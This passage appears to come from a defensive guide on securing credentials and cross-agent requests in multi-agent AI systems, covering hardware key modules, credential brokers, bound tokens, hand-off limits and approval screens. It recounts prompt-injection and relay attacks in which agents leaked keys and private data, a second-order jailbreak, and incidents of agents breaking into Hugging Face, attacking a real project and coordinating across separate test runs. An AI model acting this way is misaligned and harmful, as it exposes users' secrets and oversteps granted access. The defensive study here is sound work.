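The software doesn't have to decide whether the release agent is hostile, which it couldn't do reliably. A confused but honest agent that keeps asking for the private key gets the same answer as an attacker. The filter on drafted replies is the least dependable of these rules, because an agent that has read the key may write it in a form the filter doesn't recognise.

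## Keeping keys and tokens out of the agent's reach

The session rules work only if software detects a sign of trouble, such as a refusal, a repeated request or a key in a drafted reply. Never giving the operations agent the private key is a stronger protection, because the agent cannot disclose a key that never enters its context.

An agent can leak a secret even if the secret never enters its context. An agent that can run commands or attach files can send a file without reading it, so the secret has to be beyond the reach of its tools too.

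*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how credentials usually escape. Someone puts one in a prompt or a configuration file, and the surrounding software copies it into conversation histories, logs and memory. Later a hostile message or an ordinary mistake exposes it, and whoever receives it can use it until it expires or someone cancels it. Keeping the credential away from the agent prevents the early steps, but under every design described below, the agent can still misuse a tool that holds the credential on its behalf.

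Secrets often enter an agent's context by accident. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 skills, add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. They traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found to debugging messages. Programmers have long printed such messages, but agent software feeds a program's printed output to the model, including any secrets it contains.

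### What a thief can do with each secret

| Secret | What someone with a copy can do | What ends the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Run a server that browsers accept as the real website | A new key and certificate, and revocation of the old certificate |
| Access token | Whatever its scope permits, at any service that accepts it | Cancelling it and any tokens derived from it, or its expiry |
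| Password | Log in as the owner, create new tokens and perhaps lock the owner out | A new password, an end to open sessions and cancellation of tokens created with the old one |

After a private key leaks, renewing the certificate may not help, because some renewals keep the same key pair. The second company needs a new pair and has to ask the certificate authority to revoke the old certificate. Since March 2026, industry rules have limited new website certificates to 200 days, so without revocation a thief could use the stolen key for more than six months.

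An access token is easier to deal with because its issuer can cancel it. But services that check tokens without contacting the issuer may accept a cancelled one until it expires. An API key, which identifies a program to a service, often has no expiry date. A stolen password causes the widest damage because its owner may have used it elsewhere and the thief can use it to create access that still works after a password change.

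### What agents have given away

There appears to be no published case of an agent giving a peer agent a private key or a certificate file. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* describes the nearest case, a demonstration in which an agent gave a person its computer's private key after reading a malicious email.

The public cases of disclosure involve tokens, other credentials, configuration and personal data. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported a case of its own from March 2026, when a faulty login check exposed a researcher's agent dashboard to the internet. An attacker found the dashboard, asked an agent for the API key it used to reach its model, and got the key. Over three weeks, the attacker used it to consume about $600,000 worth of model access. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned a public social network for agents and found 572 strings in the format of an API key, posted by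 101 agents, though these were not necessarily working keys. In the ConVerse tests, Gomaa and colleagues recorded assistants disclosing personal data to outside agents.

The lack of a reported private-key leak is weak evidence that such keys are safe. Companies seldom publish their incidents, and a key in an ordinary file is as easy to read as the credentials that did leak. Disclosing a certificate alone would do no harm, but some file formats store the certificate and private key together, so a tool that returns the certificate file could return both.

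### Signing without releasing the key

A website uses its private key only to produce signatures, so the key can stay inside a device that signs on request. Such a device is called a hardware security module. For the launch website, it would work like this:

1. The module creates the key pair and releases only the public key.
2. The certificate authority issues a certificate for that public key.
3. When a visitor connects, the web server sends the module the connection data that needs a signature.
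4. The module checks that the request comes from the web server, then returns the signature.
5. The visitor's browser checks the signature against the public key in the certificate.

An agent that could read every file on the server would find no key to send. Some vaults, programs that store secrets and control access to them, offer the same signing service in software. This costs less but protects less well against someone who controls the machine.

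Anyone who can submit signing requests can still impersonate the website for as long as that access lasts. The operations agent therefore must not have access to either the module or the key. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a system that runs the approved command itself instead of lending agents a signing service for logging in to remote servers, because it is hard to control what an agent does with the signatures.

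The module's check on which program is requesting a signature can also be weak. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design for keeping agent keys in hardware, which nobody has yet fully built. Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program made the request. An attacker with administrator rights could get past the software check that the design uses instead.

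### Attaching a credential after the model has written the call

Many services expect the caller to send a token or password, so signing doesn't help. A credential broker can add it outside the agent's environment:

1. The agent writes a tool call that names the service or contains a placeholder.
2. The broker checks the destination and whether the agent may make the call.
3. The broker fetches the real credential from a vault and adds it to the request.
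4. The service responds, and the broker passes the response back to the agent.

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's earlier design ran code written by its model Claude in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its environment to expose them. Anthropic then moved the tokens to where the generated code couldn't reach them. It considered narrower tokens an obvious remedy, but they depend on guessing what a model can't do with limited access, and models keep improving.

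Working brokers are available. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes one that lets the operator list the hosts that may receive a secret. The operator can also restrict the secret to the request's headers, which are less likely than the body to contain the agent's working text. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's computer that overwrites the authentication header of requests leaving an isolated environment.

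Kenney and colleagues tested their company's own broker in September 2026. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, and the credential did not appear in the agent's environment, in the file locations they searched or at unrelated services. All 16 security checks passed. A separate connection failed because its configuration put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked. They ran only two experiments and did not test redirected requests or a compromised destination, so the results show only that the mechanism works in ordinary conditions.

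The same researchers rated eight threats before and after adding the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, but they correctly show the broker's limits.

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Malicious instructions in content the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
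| Credential with more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

An agent that never sees a credential can still be persuaded to delete something if the credential permits deletion. A broker therefore needs to restrict the request itself. Jin and colleagues' broker fixes the method, host and path of a web request and checks that its contents fit an approved form. They argue that a general-purpose proxy would leave the agent too free to redirect or reshape requests.

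Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program uses the stored secret to fetch a session token, the new token arrives unmasked. To avoid this, the operator has to do that exchange elsewhere and store the result in the vault. The vault's credentials also apply to every thread of a multi-agent session, so any agent whose definition includes the matching tool server can use them. An operator that wants a helper agent to have less access has to leave that server out of the helper's definition or run the helper in a separate session.

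### Tokens for one task and one holder

A broker can also ask the authorisation server for a new token for each task, using the token exchange described earlier. If the token covers one lookup and expires after a minute, a copy found later in a log will no longer work. But an automated attacker can use a stolen token within that minute, and expiry doesn't help while the attacker can still obtain new tokens. METR's attacker had also added a login key to the compromised machine, so short-lived tokens alone might not have ended the intrusion.

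Binding a token to its holder makes a copy useless even before it expires. One standard for this is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP:

1. The broker creates a key pair and proves to the authorisation server that it holds the private key.
2. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each call, the broker signs a short statement with the private key, giving the address, the type of request and the time.
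4. The service accepts the token only if the signature is valid and the key matches the fingerprint.

Binding a token to a key is particularly useful in delegation, where an agent regularly gives a token to another company's agent. If the release agent's token is bound to the release agent's key, the operations agent can't present it elsewhere as its own. But the binding key must also be kept secret, and a thief could copy both if the key were stored beside the token. The service also can't distinguish a sensible call from one that somebody talked the agent into making, since the broker signs both correctly.

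Ganesan's design would keep each binding key in hardware and use a separate key for every service. Trusted software, rather than the model, would supply the service's address from the live connection. An agent tricked into contacting an impostor would then have no credential that worked there. The agent could still misuse the services it was allowed to reach.

### Workload identity

The broker has to prove its own identity to the vault. If it does so with a stored password, that password becomes the secret to steal. Workload identity avoids this by identifying a program from how and where it runs. SPIFFE, an open standard, defines the format of such identities and how programs obtain them. A typical system works as follows:

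1. An administrator registers the broker's name along with properties that identify it, such as its machine, operating-system account and container.
2. When the broker starts, it asks an identity service on the same machine for its credentials, without presenting a password.
3. The identity service gets the broker's properties from the operating system and compares them with the register.
4. If they match, it issues a short-lived certificate with a private key, or a signed token, and replaces it before it expires.

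No long-lived password has to be stored in a configuration file, though such passwords are common in agent tools. Ganesan reports that the security company Astrix analyzed 5,205 open-source MCP servers and found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

The identity service can't tell apart pieces of code that have the same registered properties. If the agent can run its own commands inside the broker's container, it can request the broker's identity, so the agent and the broker have to run separately. The broker still needs a grant that names the customer, or it could become another confused deputy.

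Workload identity doesn't suit every tool. In Stevens (2026), *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, an agent uses its own identity to read a fixed set of database tables, but uses the employee's authority to search company documents. For email, the agent only proposes a message. The company's own software obtains the mail token and sends the message once an employee has approved it.

### Returning fields instead of files

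A broker protects the credentials a tool uses, but not secrets in the data the tool returns. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that a coding assistant leaked production passwords after repeatedly reading entire configuration files, though it may have needed only one setting from each.

A safer tool works like the narrowed certificate lookup. It accepts the name of a setting, checks it against an approved list and returns only that setting's value. If there is an error, it returns a short code instead of the line that caused it.

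The list needs a careful reviewer because a harmless-sounding field can contain a secret. A database address, for example, sometimes includes the password. Free text is harder to review because nobody can predict what a log message will contain. A tool can return the time and error code of a log entry and leave out the message.

### Redesigning the operations agent

With these parts, the second company can rebuild the certificate check. The table assumes the permissions and request limit set earlier.

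| Item | Before | After | What a persuaded agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | In a file the agent's tool can open | In a hardware module that accepts requests only from the web server | Nothing |
| Login for the certificate authority | In a configuration file on the server | In a vault that only the renewal service can use | Order one approved renewal |
| Access to the certificate tools | A standing password in the agent's environment | A one-task token that the broker attaches | Make calls the grant permits |
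| Certificate list | Returned in full | One website name and expiry date | Repeat the lookup up to ten times |
| Logs and settings | Whole files | No tool for them in sessions with other companies | Nothing |

The certificate authority login needs as much protection as the private key, because someone who stole the login might be able to get a valid certificate for the website with a key of their own.

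To renew the certificate, the operations agent now sends only the website's name. The broker checks the grant and the recorded approval, then calls the renewal service. That service has the module create a new key pair, obtains the certificate and installs it. The agent gets back the word "success" and a date.

Before the redesign, one bad decision by the agent could expose the private key, two other credentials and every customer's certificate details. Now the worst it can do with its tools is order an approved renewal at a bad time. That could still take the website offline if the installation went wrong, so the renewal service should confirm that the new certificate works before removing the old one.

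The remaining danger lies mainly in the vault, the broker and the renewal service. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which in June 2024 disclosed unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there. A company that moves all its credentials into a vault has fewer places to defend, but a break-in at any of them would be more serious.

A small operator that finds a hardware module excessive can get much of the benefit by removing the file tool and running the remaining tools under an operating-system account that cannot open the key file. Both are ordinary administrative changes that do not depend on the model's judgement.

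### Masking and output filters

Even after the redesign, a secret could turn up in an unexpected place, such as an old log or a staff member's message. Masking software looks for secrets in tool results and replaces any it finds before the model reads them. This is better than filtering the agent's output because it also keeps the secret out of the agent's memory and later steps.

Masking and the filter on drafted replies can both miss a secret in an unfamiliar form. A broader search pattern catches more secrets but also blocks harmless text, such as a certificate's public fingerprint. A filter that searches for an exact value needs some record of that value, which must also be protected. If the key is inside a hardware module, the filter has no copy to compare against, so it should look for the format of a private key instead.

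*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) presents a detector for credentials in agents' replies, but it excludes credentials passed as arguments in tool calls, even though agents often use such calls. The system also plants decoy credentials in the agent's context. No legitimate task needs a decoy, so a decoy in a reply is a strong sign of a leak. The decoys work only if nothing in the context reveals which credentials are real.

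In the redesigned system, no private key should be within an agent's reach. If a filter stops a message containing one, staff need to find out how the key got there.

### Replacing a secret after a suspected leak

Suspected theft is enough reason to replace a secret, since waiting for proof gives the thief more time. METR took three weeks to recognise the theft of its API key. Its staff were used to heavy usage and frequent errors, and the access was free, so there was no bill or spending limit to draw their attention to the theft. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

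The order of the response depends on the type of secret. An operator should cancel a token or API key at once, even if some work stops, because a thief can use it until then. Revoking a website's certificate before its replacement is ready could cause visitors to see a security warning. The second company should therefore create a new key pair, install the new certificate and then have the old one revoked, all within hours. Industry rules require a certificate authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has compromised its key.

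Replacing only the secret known to have leaked may not be enough. METR shut down the affected machine and replaced every credential on it, not just the stolen key. It also revoked all of the researcher's access, wiped the researcher's laptop and notified the AI company whose models the attacker had used. This broad response was necessary because the attacker had added a login key, which cancelling the API key would not have removed. After a password leak, staff should also look for new accounts, tokens and recovery addresses.

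The agents themselves may still hold copies of a secret. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that a captured secret can persist in an agent's memory and reappear in later plans. The operator should clear it from session histories, memory files and logs, but still needs to replace it because nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Chen and Zhang found that developers' copies of a skill package still contained secrets that the original author had removed.

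Running agents also have to pick up the new credential. Anthropic's vault checks for changes periodically, so a replacement takes effect in open sessions without a restart. An agent with a password in its own environment may have to restart, which gives staff a reason to put off the change. According to the survey, recovery is also slow because it is unclear who owns each secret. For every credential in the certificate check, the second company should record who can replace it and which services use it, and its staff should practise a replacement before the launch.

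## Handling requests that arrive through other agents

So far, the release agent has written to the operations agent directly. Suppose the second company adds a support agent, which answers customers and asks the operations agent for any technical facts it lacks. The release agent sends its certificate question to the support agent, which asks the operations agent. The operations agent then receives the question from another agent at its own company.

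A language model that passes on a request usually restates it. It may add a reason that seems to fit, ask for more than the original sender did, or leave out who that sender was. The operations agent then sees a valid credential and a familiar name from inside its own trust boundary. If it considers who will receive the answer and why, the recipient appears to be a colleague doing support work, but the answer will go to another company.

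The earlier protections also weaken, because the second company set up the grant, the limit of ten requests and any blocked items for the release agent. If the support agent uses its own standing account, the operations agent could give its colleague something it has already refused to the customer behind the question.

### Why colleagues learn more

Agents seem to be less careful with private information when dealing with other agents that serve the same user. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models without giving them any privacy instructions. When agents serving the same user passed information from one area of life to another, such as from health to social plans, between 40% and 67% of the private items leaked at least partly, depending on the model. When the agents served different users, the range was 14% to 29%. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, since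 leakage was worst where the private facts were closely tied to the task.

In a larger group, data can also spread to more agents, even when nobody is trying to obtain it. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same 485 scenarios with two agents and with groups of up to ten. The share of scenarios with a leak of any kind barely changed. But with no attacker, protected data reached an added agent in 35.3% of scenarios with one coordinator and six workers, and in 49.9% of those with a two-level hierarchy. The choice of agent software mattered even more, changing leakage by a factor of about 150 when the structure stayed the same.

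### The 2023 experiment

*Second-order Jailbreaks*, by Terekhov, Graux and colleagues, describes an experiment at an October 2023 hackathon in which GPT-4 tried to get a password from another model through an intermediary. Either GPT-3.5 or the small open-weight model Mistral-7B held the password, and a separate GPT-3.5 intermediary carried every message between the two. In some conversations, GPT-4 extracted the password even though the intermediary had instructions to keep GPT-4 from learning it.

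Those models are long out of date, and the rules did not allow the intermediary or the holder to end the conversation. The experiment is still a useful warning against treating a loyal intermediary as a filter, because this one did not know the password and so had nothing to compare the replies with.

### Two tests on a live platform

In April 2026, Microsoft Research reported two tests of requests passed through other agents. Both tests used the internal platform of more than 100 agents where the false audit described earlier also took place.

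In the relay test, an outsider wanted personal details that one agent held for its principal. The outsider contacted only a third agent, which wrote its own request to the holder instead of forwarding the outsider's message. The new request was fuller and more credible, and contained no trace of its origin. Over five messages, the holder disclosed a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, and the third agent passed them to the outsider. The third agent's principal did not know that the agent was acting as a go-between.

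In the propagation test, a single message went to one of six agents, each with access to its principal's wallet and private data. Every agent disclosed private data, chose another agent and passed the instructions on. After six hand-offs the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. The agents made over 100 model calls, which their principals paid for, and stopped only when they reached their action limits.

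Microsoft Research does not specify which of the platform's models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class, took part in each test. It also doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate. These case studies show that both failures can happen among agents with weeks of history on a working platform, but not how often they happen or whether the strongest models of late 2026 would behave the same way.

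Newer models may do better. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, placed an agent with an idea to spread in a team of six coding agents. When the idea was AI dominance over people, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not adopt it, while DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash did. Ideas spread much less when they had to pass through one agent to reach the others, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions protected that agent almost completely.

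That result may not carry over to requests for data, because Papadopoulos and colleagues measured whether agents adopted an idea, not whether they disclosed anything. Harmless ideas, such as a concern for whales, spread more easily than harmful ones, and a routine question from a colleague looks harmless. The researchers also developed the ideas in teams where the first agent could reach everyone, which may partly explain why the ideas spread weakly at the second step. An operator who adds a warning should check that the agent still cooperates, because general warnings made older models refuse many harmless requests.

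Agents can also pass altered instructions to one another. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a person who was not an agent's principal gained influence over its standing rules, and the agent shared the altered rules with other agents without being asked.

### Protective norms among agents

A few agents on the Microsoft platform became more cautious over time. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's private data. Another wrote the popular post on privacy mentioned earlier. According to Microsoft Research, the attacks started a discussion, the post summarized it, and new agents picked up the norm before they encountered any attacks.

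*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts telling other agents to do something were common on a public social network for agents, and that the risky ones were more likely to draw replies that enforced a norm. The study had no records of what the agents then did, so it can't show that the replies prevented any harm.

An operator shouldn't rely on such norms, because a false claim can spread through the same posts and votes. In another Microsoft test, a made-up accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting details. An agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes, and nothing in the thread led back to the attacker.

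### How far this has happened outside tests

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines three events that involved several agents.

| Event | What the agents did together | Resemblance to the Microsoft tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation | Coordinated through channels nobody had intended, and shared methods | Some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue |
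| Claude Mythos 5 attempted a real attack on an open-source project during a UK AI Security Institute test | Coordinated with agents from other test runs and used accounts those agents had created | Agents influenced one another across runs that were meant to be separate |
| The hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage | Carried out separate parts of one campaign | An agent working on one part could not see the whole |

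Anderson describes no case in which a secret passed from one agent to an outsider through an unwitting intermediary. In the first two events, agents did affect one another in ways their operators had not planned, though Anderson is cautious about how strong the effect was. The OpenAI agents that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have encouraged a choice they had partly made. The Google repository case described earlier is closer to a relay, since one agent gained the use of another's privileges, but it was a demonstration by researchers.

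It is only mildly reassuring that no relay has been reported, because the people affected might never find out about one. Each company's logs would contain an ordinary question from a known agent and an ordinary answer.

### Four remedies and what they need

Microsoft Research recommends several safeguards, including limits on hand-offs and better tracing, but did not test them. The last column below is therefore a judgement about what each safeguard would probably have changed.

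| Remedy | What it needs | Probable effect on the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the original requester's identity and purpose | A signed record that software attaches and intermediaries can't alter | The holder would have seen an outsider behind the request |
| A limit on hand-offs | A count that every onward message inherits | No effect on the relay, which had one intermediary, but an early end to the propagation |
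| A fresh permission check at each step | Current rules for every requester, and a trusted record of who that is | Tools could have refused to release data meant for the outsider |
| Records that join up | A shared identifier and an agreement to compare logs | No prevention, but a way to find the source |

### Carrying the requester's identity and purpose

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, describes what such a record could contain. Each step lists who granted permission, which agent received it, which server issued or validated the step, the time and the scope. It can also include a purpose and an identifier. A service that receives the record checks that the agent receiving permission at each step is the one granting it at the next, and that no step has a wider scope than the one before.

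This chain shows how authority passed from one party to the next, but it would not have been enough in the relay test. The third agent had its own right to send messages, so a record of its authority would have named its principal and left out the outsider. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the path that authority takes from the path that content takes. A system must track both to decide whether the party that prompted an action was entitled to do so.

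The record of who made a request and why has to come from software, since a model that rewrites the request may drop the sender's name or get it wrong. When a support agent handling a customer's message writes to an operations agent, its software should attach the customer's identity from the session and the purpose from the original grant. If the support agent is working for two customers, it has to send two requests, each with its own record.

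Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists false claims of identity or permission between agents as a separate failure mode. The list is based partly on a year of tests against deployed systems. The paper recommends that every message between agents carry a verifiable identity, and that no agent get extra permissions just for stating its role.

It also matters who can write the record. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a simulated A2A system in which a medical claim passed from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. They tried 15 kinds of tampering, such as impersonating the sender, changing the treatment or reusing an old request. The checks rejected 14 but accepted an added permission, because the check on the chain compared the names and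 the destination but not the scopes. The researchers tested that check on its own, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could have got through the whole system.

A separate experiment found a more serious weakness. The agents protected the record with a shared key, which let any holder both check the record and make a new one. The hospital's agent, which held the key, raised the claim's limit from 120 to 9,000 euros, and the insurer's agent accepted the altered record. The originator's own signature would prevent this, because an intermediary could check the original terms but not rewrite them.

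The checks added little overhead. The full set took a median of 5.1 milliseconds per hop, excluding network time, and increased the data sent from 513 to 3,870 bytes. The loss of confidentiality may matter more, because each intermediary learns who is asking and why. Where this is a concern, the record can carry a reference that only the holder's authorisation server can look up.

### Limiting hand-offs

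A hand-off limit caps how many times agents may pass a request on. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, one type of agent can delegate to another only if a rule allows it, and the system rejects any request that exceeds the rule's hand-off limit.

When an agent rewrites a request, it produces a new message, and the count would restart from zero if it were stored only in the old one. Software should therefore attach the current count to every message an agent sends while handling an incoming request.

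A limit on depth does not restrict how many agents each one contacts. With a limit of three hand-offs, a message that goes to one agent at a time reaches at most three. If every agent sends it to ten others, it could reach 10 + 100 + 1,000, or 1,110. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) treats such spread much like an epidemic. If each agent passes a message to k others, and each of those has a chance p of acting on it and passing it on, one affected agent leads on average to:

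k × p

further agents. A value below 1 means that the message tends to die out, and a value above 1 means that it tends to spread. A model with a 10% chance of passing a message on is fairly safe if messages go to five agents (0.5) but not if they go to twenty (2). A more resistant model can therefore lose its advantage on a platform where every post reaches everyone, and operators need to limit the number of recipients too.

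In the propagation test, each of the six agents passed the message to one other agent, so the value was 1. The message neither multiplied nor died out, and it circulated until the limits on actions stopped it.

The right limit on hand-offs depends on the task. The certificate check needs only two, from the release agent to the support agent and then to the operations agent. Longer projects may need more, and a limit set too low would stop legitimate work. When a request reaches the limit, the software can refer it to a member of staff instead of dropping it.

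### Checking permission again at each step

The agent or tool that holds the data has to check the original requester's permission itself, using current rules, because an intermediary's approval doesn't show that the requester may have the data. *AGENTCAP* does this by checking every grant in the chain, from the latest back to the first. It checks that each grant has a valid signature, is no broader than the one it came from, and hasn't been withdrawn, and it never relies on the result of an earlier check. Withdrawing a grant would therefore stop everything that depends on it, which ordinary token exchange does not guarantee.

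Checking every step takes more work than checking the caller alone, and it depends on the system that lists withdrawn grants. If the holder can't reach that system, it has to refuse the request or risk acting on a grant that has been withdrawn. For the certificate check, the second company could still give out the public expiry date but hold back renewals.

### Joining records across organisations

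No single agent in the relay test could have seen the whole path. The outsider's first message was in the third agent's history, and the disclosure was in the holder's. If the two agents belonged to different companies, neither company could explain the leak from its own logs.

To connect the logs, the software that receives the first request assigns it a random identifier, and every later message and tool call includes that identifier unchanged. Each company records the identifier, the time, the sender, the recipient and the names of the fields it released. The log should leave out the values of those fields, because an attacker could steal them from it. The companies also have to agree in advance how long to keep these records and who may ask to compare them, since a company has little reason to open its logs to another after an incident.

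The records must include messages between agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite earlier work in which auditing only the final outputs missed 41.7% of violations. Records that include these messages will still have a gap if an agent can use a channel that doesn't carry the identifier, such as ordinary email. An operator can close that channel, or treat anything that arrives through it as a new request from an unknown sender.

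### The certificate check through a support agent

The second company can now decide what the operations agent does when the support agent brings it a question.

| What the support agent asks for | Original requester on record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date for the launch website | Release agent, for the launch | Share the date |
| Expiry dates for all the first company's websites | Release agent, for the launch | Narrow to the launch website |
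| Names of the servers that use the certificate | Release agent, for the launch | Narrow to whether the new certificate is live |
| A renewal | Release agent, with an approval on record | Renew once, and count it against the release agent's grant |
| A renewal | A web design agency's agent with no grant | Refuse, and refer the agency to the release manager |
| Expiry date for the launch website | None | Share the date, because every visitor can see it |
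| Anything else about a customer | None | Refuse until the request arrives with a record |
| The private key | Anyone | Refuse |

The second and third requests may be honest mistakes. A support agent trying to be thorough could easily turn a question about one website into one about all of them. The operations agent doesn't have to work out why the request grew, because the tool takes the website's name from the release agent's grant.

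The request count and any blocked items should be tied to the original requester and the launch, no matter which agent relays the question. Otherwise the release agent could make ten requests itself and then more through the support agent.

The answer also travels back through the support agent, which reads it on the way. Each intermediary therefore adds another condition to the earlier rule:

allowed = U ∩ R ∩ I₁ ∩ … ∩ Iₙ ∩ P ∩ T

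I₁ to Iₙ are what each intermediary may do or learn, so adding an intermediary can only reduce what the operations agent may release by that route. If the release agent may have an item that the support agent may not see, the operations agent can send it directly to the release agent, at an address the second company already has on file.

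## Approving, recording and testing delegations

Software can answer most of the requests that reach the operations agent, because the grant and the disclosure table already determine the answers. A person still has to make a few decisions, such as whether to renew the certificate or widen a grant. The second company needs records of what happened and tests that show how often the arrangement fails.

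### Which requests need a person

A request should go to a person if no rule settles it and a mistake would be hard to undo. A request for the expiry date needs no approver, since every visitor to the website can see that date. A request for the private key needs none either, because it is always refused, and asking someone would only create a chance that they approve it by mistake.

The approver must have authority over whatever the approval affects. The release manager can approve renewing the first company's certificate, but only the second company's staff can approve releasing details about its servers.

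Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent pause a task that needs more authority than it has. If the delegating agent is itself working for someone else, it can pause its own task too, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that A2A doesn't define what such a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. By default, an agent isn't allowed to assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task. The second company therefore has to define each approval itself, as the permission table does for the renewal.

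### Keeping approval out of the agents' reach

If approval arrived as a message in the conversation, the operations agent would have to trust the sender's claim that it had been given. An agent that writes the approval request could also mislead the approver, by mistake or because another agent has persuaded it. Palo Alto Networks considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence against steering, but only if people confirm through a channel the model cannot influence. That could be a push notification or a fixed part of the application whose text no model writes.

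In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an Internet-Draft with no formal standing as a standard, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) want every approval to produce a grant from the authorisation server, which makes the final decision. A click in the agent's own window is therefore not enough. An existing login standard called CIBA lets the server contact the user directly, for example on a phone, but they concede that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task.

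For the renewal, the process could work like this:

1. The operations agent calls the renewal tool, which finds no approval on record and pauses the task.
2. The second company's authorisation server notifies the release manager, using contact details already on file.
3. The manager logs in to the second company's customer portal and reads a request that software has built from the grant and the recorded tool call.
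4. If the manager approves, the server records the decision and permits that one renewal.
5. If any detail of the call changes afterwards, the approval lapses.

### What the approver needs to see

An action can look harmless but break a restriction the user set earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file containing the full invoice data. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal, so an approver can spot the problem only by knowing the restriction and where the file's contents came from.

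Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
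| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The statement of the combined effect may have helped too, but the study was too small to tell. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they may have been unusually alert because half of the requests were unsafe. The software that supplied the evidence did better when Hossain and colleagues let it block actions by itself, reducing one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

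The release manager's screen can be short:

| Item | Text for the renewal |
|---|---|
| Original task | Make sure the launch website's certificate is valid on launch day |
| Exact action | Renew that certificate once, with a new key pair |
| Recipient | The first company's release agent, which gets the result and the new date |
| Scope | This website only, within 24 hours |
| Combined effect | The website's servers start using the new certificate |

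The description of the original task should come from the purpose recorded in the grant, since the agents may have restated it. This description helps the manager judge the request, but software can't enforce it because, as AGNTCY points out, nothing can reliably check a tool call against a goal written in ordinary prose. The permission itself therefore has to name the action and the website.

### Approval fatigue

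People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers rejected. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

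An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and adding those the testers caught would have raised the total to only 943. The gap between the check and the testers is too large to ignore, even though Anthropic published these results to promote the check, the testers were not working on their own projects, and the commands did not involve disclosures between agents.

Reducing the number of prompts may not solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those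 rules only postponed the decision and provided little protection, because people approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that came back to them. This group saw only the actions its rules referred back, and some of its members joined after random assignment had ended, so the rules may not have caused the higher approval rate.

Habit also makes past approvals a poor guide to what people want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 users chose "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts. Its system limits the damage by tying each such choice to a specific boundary. In the certificate check, "Always Allow" should likewise never extend beyond the launch website. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety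 Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risk that an attacker could also exploit fatigue.

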